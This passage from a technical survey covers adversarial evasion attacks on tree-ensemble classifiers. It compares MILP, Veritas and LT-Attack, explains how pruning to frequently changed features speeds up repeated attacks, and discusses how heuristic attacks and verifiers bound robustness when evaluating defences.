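Exact solvers can now handle single inputs on medium-sized models, but most uses of an attack involve thousands of inputs. Measuring adversarial accuracy, for example, means attacking the whole test set, because it is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that no change within a set distance can flip. Adversarial training also needs many examples. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, for instance, adds adversarial copies equal to a quarter of the training data. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, checks the safety of ensembles that choose actions, which also requires many similar queries to one model. Real attackers may need many examples too. Some domain name registries use a model to flag malicious registrations, and scammers probably have to register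 many domains.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* reports that the MILP takes from about 10 to more than 2,500 seconds per input on reasonably large datasets. At that rate, 100,000 inputs would take between 11 days and about eight years.

The attacks described so far start from scratch on every input, except for LIRE, which lists its boxes once and reuses them. An attacker can save time by solving an easier problem for each input or by reusing results from earlier attacks.

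### Any example within a fixed distance

Adversarial accuracy doesn't require r*, only whether an adversarial example exists within the chosen distance. Veritas answers this question directly. It always extends the partial leaf tuple with the highest upper bound on its score, and an attacker who wants a positive score can stop in any of three situations:

- A complete tuple has a positive score, so its box contains an adversarial example within the distance.
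- The highest upper bound among the unfinished tuples is negative and no complete tuple has a positive score, so no adversarial example exists within the distance.
- Time runs out, and the question stays open.

Veritas can reach complete tuples sooner by multiplying its estimate for the remaining trees by a factor ε between 0 and 1. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, the highest possible score is then at most the score found divided by ε. For example, if ε = 0.5 and the search finds a score of 3, no allowed input could score above 6. This rule fails if leaf values can be negative. With the same ε, a score of −2 would give an upper limit of −4, which is below the score already found. Adding a constant to each tree's leaf values so that none is negative makes the rule valid for the shifted score.

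Veritas searches for the highest score and doesn't minimize the change to the input. With an L-infinity limit of 6 around (2, 2), every leaf of the example ensemble is within reach, so Veritas returns the box with a score of +5. The nearest point of that box, just past (7, 6), is 5 away from (2, 2), although r* is 2.

The difference can be much larger on trained models. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos, Kuzelka and Davis attacked boosted models trained on MNIST, limiting the L-infinity change to .3. The average change was .289 for Veritas and .006 for the MILP. Both methods can show that an adversarial example exists within .3, but only the MILP's result measures how close the nearest one is.

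Veritas can also estimate r* by repeating the search at different distances. The 2020 version of the Veritas paper reports 1,260 such estimates, of ten steps each, on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5. In 99% of them, Veritas proved what the smallest distance was, to the nearest whole pixel level.

For larger models, the 2021 version reports lower bounds on r* instead of exact values. These are the average times per input and the quality of the bounds under L-infinity:

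| Dataset | MILP | Veritas | Speed-up | Veritas's bound as a share of r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn | 9.31 s | 0.33 s | 28 | 99.5% |
| covtype | 37.3 s | 0.505 s | 74 | 99.2% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.66 s | 1.6 s | 0.4 | 95.1% |
| webspam | 36.2 s | 1.34 s | 27 | 94.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 6.47 s | 13 | 90.8% |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 1.45 s | 1,828 | 88.1% |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 2.21 s | 14 | 85.5% |

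These models have the same numbers and depths of trees as those in the 2020 LT-Attack experiments, where LT-Attack took between .007 and .370 seconds per input. Veritas is therefore about 7 to 47 times slower at estimating r*. This comparison is rough, because the computers differ and Veritas returns a lower bound here while LT-Attack returns an adversarial example.

When the distance is fixed, Veritas is instead the faster attack. Cascioli and colleagues attacked 10,000 inputs on each of four datasets and found it 25 to 60 times as fast as LT-Attack, with the same success rate. But LT-Attack keeps shrinking its changes after it has found one within the limit, which this task doesn't require. If it ran from its usual 20 starting points in these tests, using just one would remove much of Veritas's lead, though LT-Attack might then succeed less often.

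In the 2021 Veritas experiments, stopping each MILP run once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes of the solver's 114-hour total. A wide gap between the bounds can come from a weak lower bound as well as a poor solution, so this figure doesn't show how early the solver first had a good adversarial example.

### The same few features

To see what attacks on one model have in common, Cascioli and colleagues used the MILP to generate 10,000 adversarial examples each for MNIST and webspam and counted how often each feature changed. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. In their conference slides, they put this share at 10% to 15%.

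Some parts of an ensemble may be disproportionately sensitive, so that crossing a few thresholds there shifts the score a lot. Training may create such parts because it uses any feature that improves accuracy, even a fragile one.

The L-infinity norm may add some noise to the counts, because an adversarial example that is optimal under this norm can include unnecessary changes.

### Pruning the trees

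If an attack may change only the frequently changed features, the others keep their original values, so the result of every test on them is known in advance. Pruning replaces each of these tests with the branch that the input would take and discards the other branch.

Suppose that the attacker may change only x1 in the example ensemble, so x2 stays at 2:

- Tree 1 tests only x1 and stays as it is.
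- Tree 2 tests only x2 and becomes the constant −1.
- Tree 3 keeps its test at x1 = 7. The test below it, whether x2 is at most 3, always succeeds, so two leaves remain: −1 if x1 is at most 7, and +2 otherwise.

Four of the 12 leaf tuples remain, and three of them are valid. The score is −4 for x1 up to 4, −1 for x1 above 4 and up to 7, and +2 for x1 above 7. The MILP now needs two test variables instead of four, and four leaf variables instead of seven with Tree 2 as a constant.

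The only adversarial examples left have x1 above 7. The nearest is just past (7, 2), at a distance of 5 under L1, L2 and L-infinity. The search can't reach the optimum just past (4, 3), because that requires changing x2. Fixing x1 instead would also miss the optimum, since the nearest adversarial example would then be just past (2, 6), at a distance of 4.

With a fixed distance, pruning can make the search miss adversarial examples altogether. The next table gives the highest-scoring box that Veritas would find under different L-infinity limits, if its score is positive:

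| Limit | All features | x2 fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | none |
| 2.5 | +1, just past (4, 3) | none |
| 4.5 | +4, just past (4, 6) | none |
| 5.5 | +5, just past (7, 6) | +2, just past (7, 2) |

The full model also misclassifies any adversarial example that the pruned search finds. Every removed branch requires a fixed feature to have a different value, so the search never reaches those branches. The pruned and full ensembles therefore give the same score to every point the search can try, and to the original input.

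A failed pruned search is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist that changes one of the fixed features. Cascioli and colleagues call a result a false negative if the pruned search reports that no example exists but the full search finds one. The pruned search in the table gives false negatives at limits of 2.5 and 4.5.

### How many features to keep

Keeping fewer features makes the search faster but causes more false negatives. Cascioli and colleagues choose the number as follows:

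1. Attack 100 inputs with the full search and rank the features by how often they change.
2. Keep the top 5% of features and attack the next 100 inputs with the pruned search. If it fails on an input, run the full search to see whether the failure is a false negative.
3. If false negatives are rare enough, keep this set of features. Otherwise, update the ranking and repeat step 2 with the top 10%, then 20%, then 30%, using 100 new inputs each time.
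4. If all four sets fail, use the top 40% without another test.

They don't go beyond 40%, because the full search is more efficient above that. The whole procedure uses at most 500 inputs, and the attack on each of them counts towards the total.

The test in step 3 aims for 90% confidence that the true false negative rate is below 25%. Because the method draws inputs without replacement, the number of false negatives in a batch follows a hypergeometric distribution. A bad set could pass any of the four tests by chance, so the method divides the permitted 10% risk of error equally among them, allowing 2.5% for each.

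For batches of 100 from 10,000 inputs, a set therefore passes if its batch contains at most 16 false negatives. If the true rate were 25%, a batch would contain 16 or fewer about 2.1% of the time, which is within the permitted risk, and 17 or fewer about 3.7% of the time, which exceeds it.

The guarantee doesn't cover the 40% set, which the method used in 17 of 300 runs. It also covers only false reports that no example exists. A pruned search that runs out of time also leaves the attacker without an example, but it doesn't count as a false negative.

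### What happens when the pruned search fails

Cascioli and colleagues propose two algorithms that differ only in how they handle a failure. Both prune the ensemble separately for each input, because the values of the fixed features change from input to input.

When the pruned search fails, the "pruned" method moves on to the next input, while the "mixed" method runs the full search and so finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would. In the experiments, the full search had a limit of one minute per input. The pruned search had one second with the MILP and a tenth of a second with Veritas, so that the mixed method would lose little time before starting the full search.

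The mixed method suits measuring adversarial accuracy because it gives the same result as the full search. The pruned method may suit adversarial training better, since it generates more examples in the same time and a few missed inputs may not matter.

### Speed-ups and missed inputs

Cascioli and colleagues used ten two-class datasets with 33 to 784 features. Some, including MNIST, originally had more classes, which they merged into two. They trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 4 to 6, as well as random forests and GROOT forests (random forests trained to resist attacks) with trees of depth 10. The forests had 50 trees when attacked with Veritas but 25 when attacked with the MILP, which would otherwise have taken too long. In each of five rounds of training and testing, they attacked 10,000 test inputs for each combination of dataset, model and attack.

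These are the results for XGBoost. The missed inputs are those for which the full search finds an adversarial example but the pruned method doesn't:

| Dataset | MILP, full | Pruned | Mixed | Missed by pruned | Veritas, full | Pruned | Mixed | Missed by pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 9.9 min | 3.3× | 2.1× | 11.3% | 5.3 s | 1.7× | 1.4× | 11.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 h | 4.9× | 3.9× | 3.9% | 43.6 s | 1.4× | 1.3× | 3.8% |
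| HIGGS | 3.3 h | 4.1× | 1.8× | 19.6% | 20.4 s | 2.9× | 2.4× | 2.9% |
| MiniBooNE | over 6 h | 10.9× | 3.4× | 8.3% | 1.2 min | 8.4× | 5.9× | 3.8% |
| MNIST | 23.9 min | 6.9× | 5.1× | 4.0% | 47.9 s | 2.5× | 2.1× | 7.5% |
| prostate | 12.8 min | 3.4× | 2.8× | 6.7% | 9.9 s | 2.5× | 2.2× | 6.2% |
| roadsafety | 10.7 min | 3.0× | 2.0× | 12.8% | 11.4 s | 2.7× | 2.1× | 9.7% |
| sensorless | 29.8 min | 2.3× | 2.1× | 7.1% | 12.1 s | 2.9× | 1.8× | 14.8% |
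| vehicle | 2.5 h | 5.9× | 3.4× | 12.2% | 19.4 min | 15.6× | 1.9× | 13.8% |
| webspam | 24.2 min | 5.7× | 3.7× | 8.7% | 18.8 s | 2.6× | 2.1× | 10.2% |

The speed-ups for the MILP on MiniBooNE are estimates, because the full search reached its overall six-hour limit with 43% of the inputs left. Another table in the paper gives 9.0 instead of 10.9 for the pruned method.

On these boosted models, switching from the MILP to Veritas saves more time than reusing features. On the nine datasets where the full MILP finished, the full Veritas search was about 8 to 580 times as fast. On MNIST, Veritas reduced the time from 24 minutes to 48 seconds, and pruning then reduced it to 19 seconds. Veritas doesn't guarantee the smallest change, so the speed-ups for the MILP matter more to someone who needs that guarantee.

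The speedups are larger on forests, which take longer to attack. Averaged over both attacks, the pruned method was 4.7 times as fast as the full search on XGBoost, 9.4 times on random forests and 11.4 times on GROOT forests. The mixed method's averages were 2.7, 3.5 and 4.9. The largest speedup was on a GROOT forest for Fashion-MNIST, where the pruned method reduced Veritas's time from 32 minutes to 53 seconds.

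Over all the experiments, the selected sets contained 17% of the features on average. The mixed method fell back to the full search for 10.5% of the inputs. If these inputs took as long as the others, the mixed method could be up to 9.5 times as fast as the full search, but they can take much longer. With Veritas on the vehicle forests, the mixed method ran the full search on a third of the inputs, which took about 34 minutes. Running the full search on all the inputs took 43 minutes, and the mixed method was only 1.1 times as fast overall.

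The false negative rate averaged 7.5% and reached at most 17.1%, well below the 25% threshold. However, timeouts matter on some models. On the same vehicle forests, the pruned method missed 33% of the inputs that the full search could attack, roughly half of them because it ran out of time.

The settings also affect the speed. In a test with Veritas on XGBoost models for MiniBooNE, the mixed method was 6.3 times as fast as the full search when the threshold for false negatives was 10% or 25%. A threshold of 5% kept more features and lowered the speed-up to 3.7 times. Unless the required confidence was 95%, a threshold of 50% left too few features, so the method fell back more often and the speed-up dropped to 1.9 times.

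All these ensembles are small compared with the 300-tree HIGGS model and the 400-tree digit model in the LT-Attack experiments. Cascioli and colleagues expect larger gains on more complex models. As they increased the number of trees on MNIST, up to 100, the full search slowed down much more than the pruned and mixed methods.

### Larger changes

The mixed method always finds an adversarial example if the full search can, but not necessarily the nearest one. If the pruned search succeeds, the method stops there, even if changing a fixed feature would allow a smaller change. These are the average L-infinity changes that the MILP found on five of the XGBoost datasets:

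| Dataset | Full search | Mixed method | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | .011 | .016 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | .034 | .056 | 1.6 |
| covtype | .018 | .038 | 2.1 |
| vehicle | .017 | .042 | 2.5 |
| MNIST | .006 | .020 | 3.3 |

An exact solver on a pruned ensemble is therefore only a heuristic attack on the full ensemble. Its ratio on MNIST is higher than LT-Attack's 2.07 on a different, larger digit model. Estimating average robustness with the mixed method would make these models look 1.5 to 3.3 times as robust as they are.

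Averages for the pruned method can mislead in the other direction because they leave out the inputs it misses. On the GROOT forests for roadsafety, its average change was .075, below the optimal average of .092. It can't find a change smaller than the optimal one for any single input, so it must have missed many of the inputs that need larger changes.

Pruning affects Veritas differently. With fewer features to change, Veritas can't raise the score as far, so the model misclassifies its examples with less confidence. On XGBoost, the predicted probability of the wrong class was 0.07 to 0.27 lower on average with pruning. The changes to the inputs also became slightly smaller on most datasets, and on MiniBooNE the average fell from 0.060 to 0.026.

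### Where reuse applies

Reusing features helps only when the model has many features. Cascioli and colleagues found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features, or on purely categorical data. They tested only the L-infinity norm, so the size of the gain under L1 and L2 is unknown.

The selected features are also specific to one model. Adversarial boosting changes the model between rounds, so an attacker would have to recheck the features after each round or risk missing new weaknesses.

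Cascioli and colleagues expect other attacks to benefit from pruning, although they tested only the MILP and Veritas. LT-Attack could plausibly benefit because its neighbourhood tends to grow with the number of features. Nobody appears to have tried this or directly extended the method in work published in 2025 or 2026. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) addresses the related problem of measuring how sensitive an ensemble is, using a symbolic and compositional approach.

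## What a fast attack shows about a model's robustness

An adversarial example proves that the model has a weakness at that distance from the input, and anyone can check the example by running the model on it. A failed heuristic search does not prove that the model is robust, because the search may have missed an example. The pruned searches in the previous section, for instance, missed examples that the full search found.

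Adversarial accuracy measured with a heuristic attack is an upper bound on the model's true adversarial accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples within the chosen distance for 300 of them. The true adversarial accuracy on these inputs is at most 70%, because a better attack could succeed on more of them.

### Bounds from both sides

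A verifier adds a lower bound on r*. For the input (2, 2) in the example ensemble, the bounds from the first section are 2 and 4 under L1. Whether they are enough depends on how far the attacker can move the input:

- At a limit of 1.5, the verifier proves that the input is safe.
- At a limit of 4.5, the attack's example proves that it isn't.
- At a limit of 3.5, neither method gives an answer.

To measure adversarial accuracy exactly, a researcher can therefore run the two fast methods on every input and use the exact solver only on inputs where neither method determines whether an adversarial example exists.

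Averages over many inputs work in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran LT-Attack, a verifier and the MILP on ordinary boosted models and on models trained to resist L-infinity changes. These are the average L-infinity distances:

| Dataset | Ordinary: verifier | Optimum | LT-Attack | Robust: verifier | Optimum | LT-Attack | Certain gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .011 | .014 | .029 | .255 | .278 | .298 | 8.8× | 19.9× |
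| Fashion-MNIST | .012 | .013 | .028 | .075 | .078 | .098 | 2.7× | 6.0× |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | .053 | .065 | .097 | .311 | .317 | .331 | 3.2× | 4.9× |
| diabetes | .047 | .056 | .059 | .119 | .121 | .122 | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| covtype | .021 | .028 | .032 | .031 | .044 | .047 | none | 1.6× |
| ijcnn | .027 | .031 | .033 | .032 | .036 | .038 | none | 1.2× |

Dividing the verifier's lower bound for the robust model by LT-Attack's average for the ordinary one gives a guaranteed minimum gain from robust training, without the MILP. On MNIST, the average r* is at most .029 for the ordinary model and at least .255 for the robust model, so robust training made it at least 8.8 times as large.

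On covtype and ijcnn, the intervals for the two models overlap, so the bounds can't show that robust training helped. The optimum rose on both datasets, but by less than the uncertainty in the bounds.

The actual gains are less precise on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and covtype, where the MILP ran on fewer inputs than the other methods.

Looser bounds can fail to show even a large gain in robustness. Under L1, the average r* on Fashion-MNIST lies between .013 and .260 for the ordinary model and between .077 and 1.20 for the robust one. These intervals overlap, although the optimum rose about fourfold, from .181 to .720.

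### How the attack changes the apparent value of a defence

A researcher without a verifier might measure a defence by how much larger an attack's changes become. The answer then depends heavily on the attack. The next table uses Zhang and colleagues' main L-infinity results, which cover different numbers of inputs from the experiment above:

| Method | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, robust | Gain on MNIST | Gain on Fashion-MNIST | Gain on MNIST 2 vs 6 |
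|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP (optimum) | .014 | .270 | 19.3× | 5.8× | 4.8× |
| LT-Attack | .029 | .290 | 10.0× | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| Cube | .056 | .296 | 5.3× | 2.7× | 2.4× |
| HSJA | .117 | .389 | 3.3× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| SignOPT | .195 | .513 | 2.6× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| Region search | .983 | .690 | 0.70× | 0.98× | 0.70× |

On MNIST, robust training makes the smallest adversarial perturbation about 19 times as large, but it appears only 10 times as large when measured with LT-Attack and 2.6 times with SignOPT. When measured with region search, robust training appears to make the model less robust.

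The measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by the attack's ratio to the optimum on the robust model and divided by its ratio on the ordinary model. For Cube on MNIST, these ratios are about 1.1 and 4, so the measured gain is 5.3 when the true gain is 19.3.

All the attacks come relatively closer to the optimum on the robust model, partly because a pixel can change by at most 1. An attack's average change can be up to 71 times too large when the optimum is .014, but only up to 3.7 times when it is .270. Most of the error in the measured gain therefore comes from the ordinary model. In a test of only the robust MNIST model, Cube would seem almost as good as LT-Attack, at .296 against .290.

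The loss under region search probably reflects where the model's thresholds are. A model trained to resist changes of .3 should have few thresholds very close to 0 or 1, where most pixel values in a digit image fall. When the threshold is in the middle of the range, clipping a black pixel to the box of a white one moves it only just past the middle, instead of almost to white.

The averages also cover different numbers of inputs: 500 for ordinary models (50 for the slowest methods) and up to 5,000 for robust models (500 to 1,000 for the MILP). This difference seems to matter little on MNIST, where the first experiment gives similar gains of 19.9 for the MILP and 10.3 for LT-Attack.

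On ijcnn, however, the apparent effect of robust training differs between experiments. In the main tables, the average optimal perturbation falls from .031 to .022 after robust training and LT-Attack's average falls from .033 to .025, so the training appears to reduce robustness. In the first experiment, which used 500 inputs for each model, both averages rise. A fair comparison should attack the same inputs before and after the defence.

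An attack can also make a defence look better than it is. On MNIST under L1, LT-Attack finds perturbations 1.65 times the optimal size on the ordinary model and 2.33 times on the robust one, so the measured gain in robustness is about 1.4 times the true gain. This can happen whenever a defence makes the attack's search harder.

Comparisons between kinds of model have the same problem. Kantchelian and colleagues compared a boosted model and a random forest with five other digit classifiers, and the two tree ensembles were the least robust under all four norms. The researchers computed the exact optimum for the tree ensembles, two linear models and a model built from many linear classifiers, but they had only heuristic attacks for a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM). The tree ensembles are therefore certainly less robust on this test than the other three models solved exactly,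 but a better attack on the neural network or the SVM might narrow the gap.

### Adversarial boosting

Fast attacks can also help to build a defence, as coordinate descent does in Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting. Ordinary boosting fits every new tree to the same training images, whereas adversarial boosting adds new attacked images before each tree:

1. Attack each of the 11,876 training images on the current model, changing at most 28 pixels.
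2. Add the attacked copies to the original images, with their correct labels.
3. Train the next tree on the combined set of 23,752 images.
4. Discard the copies and return to step 1, until the model has completed 1,000 rounds.

After the prediction flips, the attack continues changing pixels to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong class, within a limit of 28 pixels. The researchers chose this limit because changing 28 of the 784 pixels isn't enough to make a handwritten 2 look like a 6.

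Over 1,000 rounds, the method makes almost 12 million attacked images. An exact solver that took ten seconds per image would need nearly four years, so the training depends on a fast attack, even if its examples aren't optimal.

The hardened model had a slightly lower test error than the original, 0.20% instead of 0.25%, which is a difference of about one image out of 1,990. It needed deeper trees to reach an acceptable error, with a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4.

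The modified boosted model had higher measured L0 robustness than the SVM, previously the most robust model in the comparison. But it was less robust than the original boosted model under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

The training attack may explain this. It can change a pixel by any amount, so it can cross a threshold at any distance from the pixel's original value. Training on the attacked copies therefore tends to make the model rely on more pixels, but does little to move its thresholds far from the original values.

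The norms can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose that all features of an input are 0. Model A changes its prediction if x1 rises above 0.5. Model B has three stumps, which test whether x1, x2 and x3 are above 0.1, and changes its prediction if two of them are.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

Model B is twice as robust under L0 but less robust under the other three norms. An evaluation that used only the L0 attack from training would not measure the losses.

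### Starting the solver from an attack's answer

The MILP solver did not finish on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the fast attack's answer (a warm start) and used the best example it found in an hour.

A warm start helps because the solver uses branch and bound. It repeatedly divides the problem into smaller cases, such as "x1 is above 7" and "x1 is at most 7", and computes a lower bound on the distance in each. It can discard a case if this bound is at least as large as the distance of the best solution so far. Suppose the solver is given the point just past (2, 6), at an L1 distance of 4, as its starting solution for the example ensemble. It can immediately discard every case with x1 above 7, because all points there are at least 5 away from (2, 2).

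The starting solution doesn't affect the final answer if the solver finishes. If the solver stops early, the distance to its best example is only an upper bound on r*, however good the starting solution was.

This makes the losses from adversarial boosting more certain than the gain. The researchers know r* exactly for the original model but have only upper bounds for the hardened one. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, these bounds are lower than the original model's values, so robustness fell on these images. Under L0, the upper bound is higher than the original value, but the hardened model's true r* could be lower than that bound. A lower bound from the solver or a verifier would show how much of the L0 gain is real.

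Gerlach and colleagues use warm starts when choosing a suitable perturbation size for each dataset. They measure how often an exact attack succeeds within different distances, and for each input they store the nearest adversarial example found so far. If that example lies within the next distance they try, they already know that the attack succeeds. Otherwise, they run the solver again, starting from the stored example.

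### How recent studies test tree ensembles

Zhang and colleagues hoped that LT-Attack would become a standard test for tree ensembles, as FGSM and PGD are for neural networks. Not all recent studies use an attack of this kind.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, from July 2026, tests random forests and XGBoost models on four cybersecurity datasets with three black-box attacks. ZOO estimates a gradient from small trial steps. Square makes random changes and keeps those that increase the model's loss. HopSkipJump is the HSJA of the earlier experiments. The study reports a robustness index, which is the model's average accuracy as the L-infinity limit rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature:

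| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | random forest | .977 | .915 | .793 | .805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | .981 | .980 | .362 | .653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | .964 | .806 | .184 | .844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | .974 | .886 | .299 | .806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | random forest | .998 | .679 | .482 | .517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | .998 | .973 | .460 | .516 |
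| HIKARI-2021 | random forest | .998 | .654 | .492 | .619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | .999 | .997 | .438 | .894 |

ZOO makes the XGBoost models look almost perfectly robust on three datasets, because its small steps usually leave the score unchanged. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference on the phishing data. The gap between ZOO and Square on XGBoost was also stable over five random seeds, averaging 0.53 to 0.58 per dataset.

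The study therefore recommends Square as the main test for tree ensembles. Square reveals weaknesses, but its index is only an upper bound on the true index. On UNSW-NB15, a researcher who ran only HopSkipJump would give the random forest an index of .844 and miss most of the weakness that Square finds. Square could miss weaknesses in the same way, and these results can't show how many.

Black-box attacks are especially likely to miss narrow boxes. Suppose a model makes an error only if x1 is between 4 and 4.01 and x2 is between 3 and 3.01. Random changes will seldom land in this box, and the model's outputs at nearby points may not indicate that it exists. An attack that reads the trees can find the box's limits among the thresholds and clip the input to the box.

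Such an attack would have been practical in this study. The models had 100 or 200 trees with a maximum depth of 5 to 8 or 12, and the researchers attacked at most 300 inputs per model. LT-Attack took well under a second per input on boosted models with hundreds of trees. The researchers explain that they didn't run black-box attacks on their neural network because white-box attacks are stronger when the gradients are available. The same reasoning favours attacks that read the trees' thresholds when the trees are available.

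The choice of attack also affects the study's defence, which retrains the models on examples from Square. For XGBoost on the phishing data, retraining raises the index under Square from .372 to .755 but lowers it under ZOO from .977 to .928. The lower ZOO index probably means that ZOO works slightly better on the retrained model, not that the model has become weaker. The gain under Square is harder to interpret because Square also produced the training examples. On UNSW-NB15, the retrained XGBoost model improves under all three attacks, by .045 to .081, which is better evidence of a general gain.

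These attacks can also exaggerate the danger from real attackers. They change features independently, but in a network connection, for example, the number of bytes limits the number of packets. Some adversarial examples may therefore describe connections that can't exist. An attack that reads the trees has the same problem unless it includes such constraints.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows how an exact solver can determine what a failed attack means. It tests network intrusion detectors with SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one feature at a time to either end of its allowed range. At a distance of 0.5, the random forest still detected 99.8% of the changed attack connections and XGBoost 99.3%.

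SimBA can miss an interval of values that cause errors. If a model makes an error only when x1 is between 4 and 7, and x1 can move by up to 6 from its original value of 2, SimBA tries −4 and 8 and finds no error. It can also miss changes that cause an error only in combination. The researchers therefore solved the exact problem with the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues. This confirmed that both models were robust to the allowed changes, which SimBA alone could not have shown.

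Gerlach and colleagues also use the MILP to measure adversarial accuracy, after a heuristic method by Zhang and colleagues gave inconsistent results in their preliminary tests. On a fraud dataset, the accuracy of an ordinary random forest falls from 77% to 10% under attack, while that of a GROOT forest falls only from 77% to 76%. Because the MILP is exact, the GROOT forest's higher accuracy under attack can't be explained by a heuristic attack failing to find adversarial examples.

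Even an exact measurement of robustness is useful only alongside ordinary accuracy, because a model that assigns every input to the same class has no adversarial examples. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models gained robustness by mostly predicting the majority class.

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds XGBoost and LightGBM, another package for boosted trees, to a group of intrusion detectors partly because gradient-based attacks work poorly on them. This doesn't protect the trees from LT-Attack or the MILP, which don't use gradients. The system also contains a neural network and other models, so an attacker couldn't run LT-Attack on all of it unchanged, but they could attack the tree models and test whether the resulting examples fool the rest.

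### When label-only access is the right assumption

Label-only tests are appropriate for measuring how easily an outsider can fool a deployed service. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, study an attacker who can submit inputs and see only the predicted class. The attacker wants to use few queries, because each one may cost money or increase the risk of detection. Their proposed defence trains many classifiers on different sets of features and uses a random selection of them for each prediction. They measure its strength by the number of queries an attacker needs.

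A higher query count means the attacker must do more work to find an adversarial example, but the example may be just as close to the original input. Two models can have the same r* even if attacking one takes ten times as many queries. If the model file later leaks, the attacker can search for adversarial examples without those queries.

Random selection complicates the white-box case too, because the same input can receive different predictions. An attacker who can read all the classifiers would have to find a change that causes a wrong prediction under most of the possible selections. r* would also need a new definition, such as the smallest change that succeeds at least 90% of the time.

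The label-only assumption is also wrong if attackers can obtain the model, for example because it runs on their own devices. A developer who wants to know the model's worst-case weakness has no reason to limit testing to attacks that see only labels, since they already have every threshold and leaf value.
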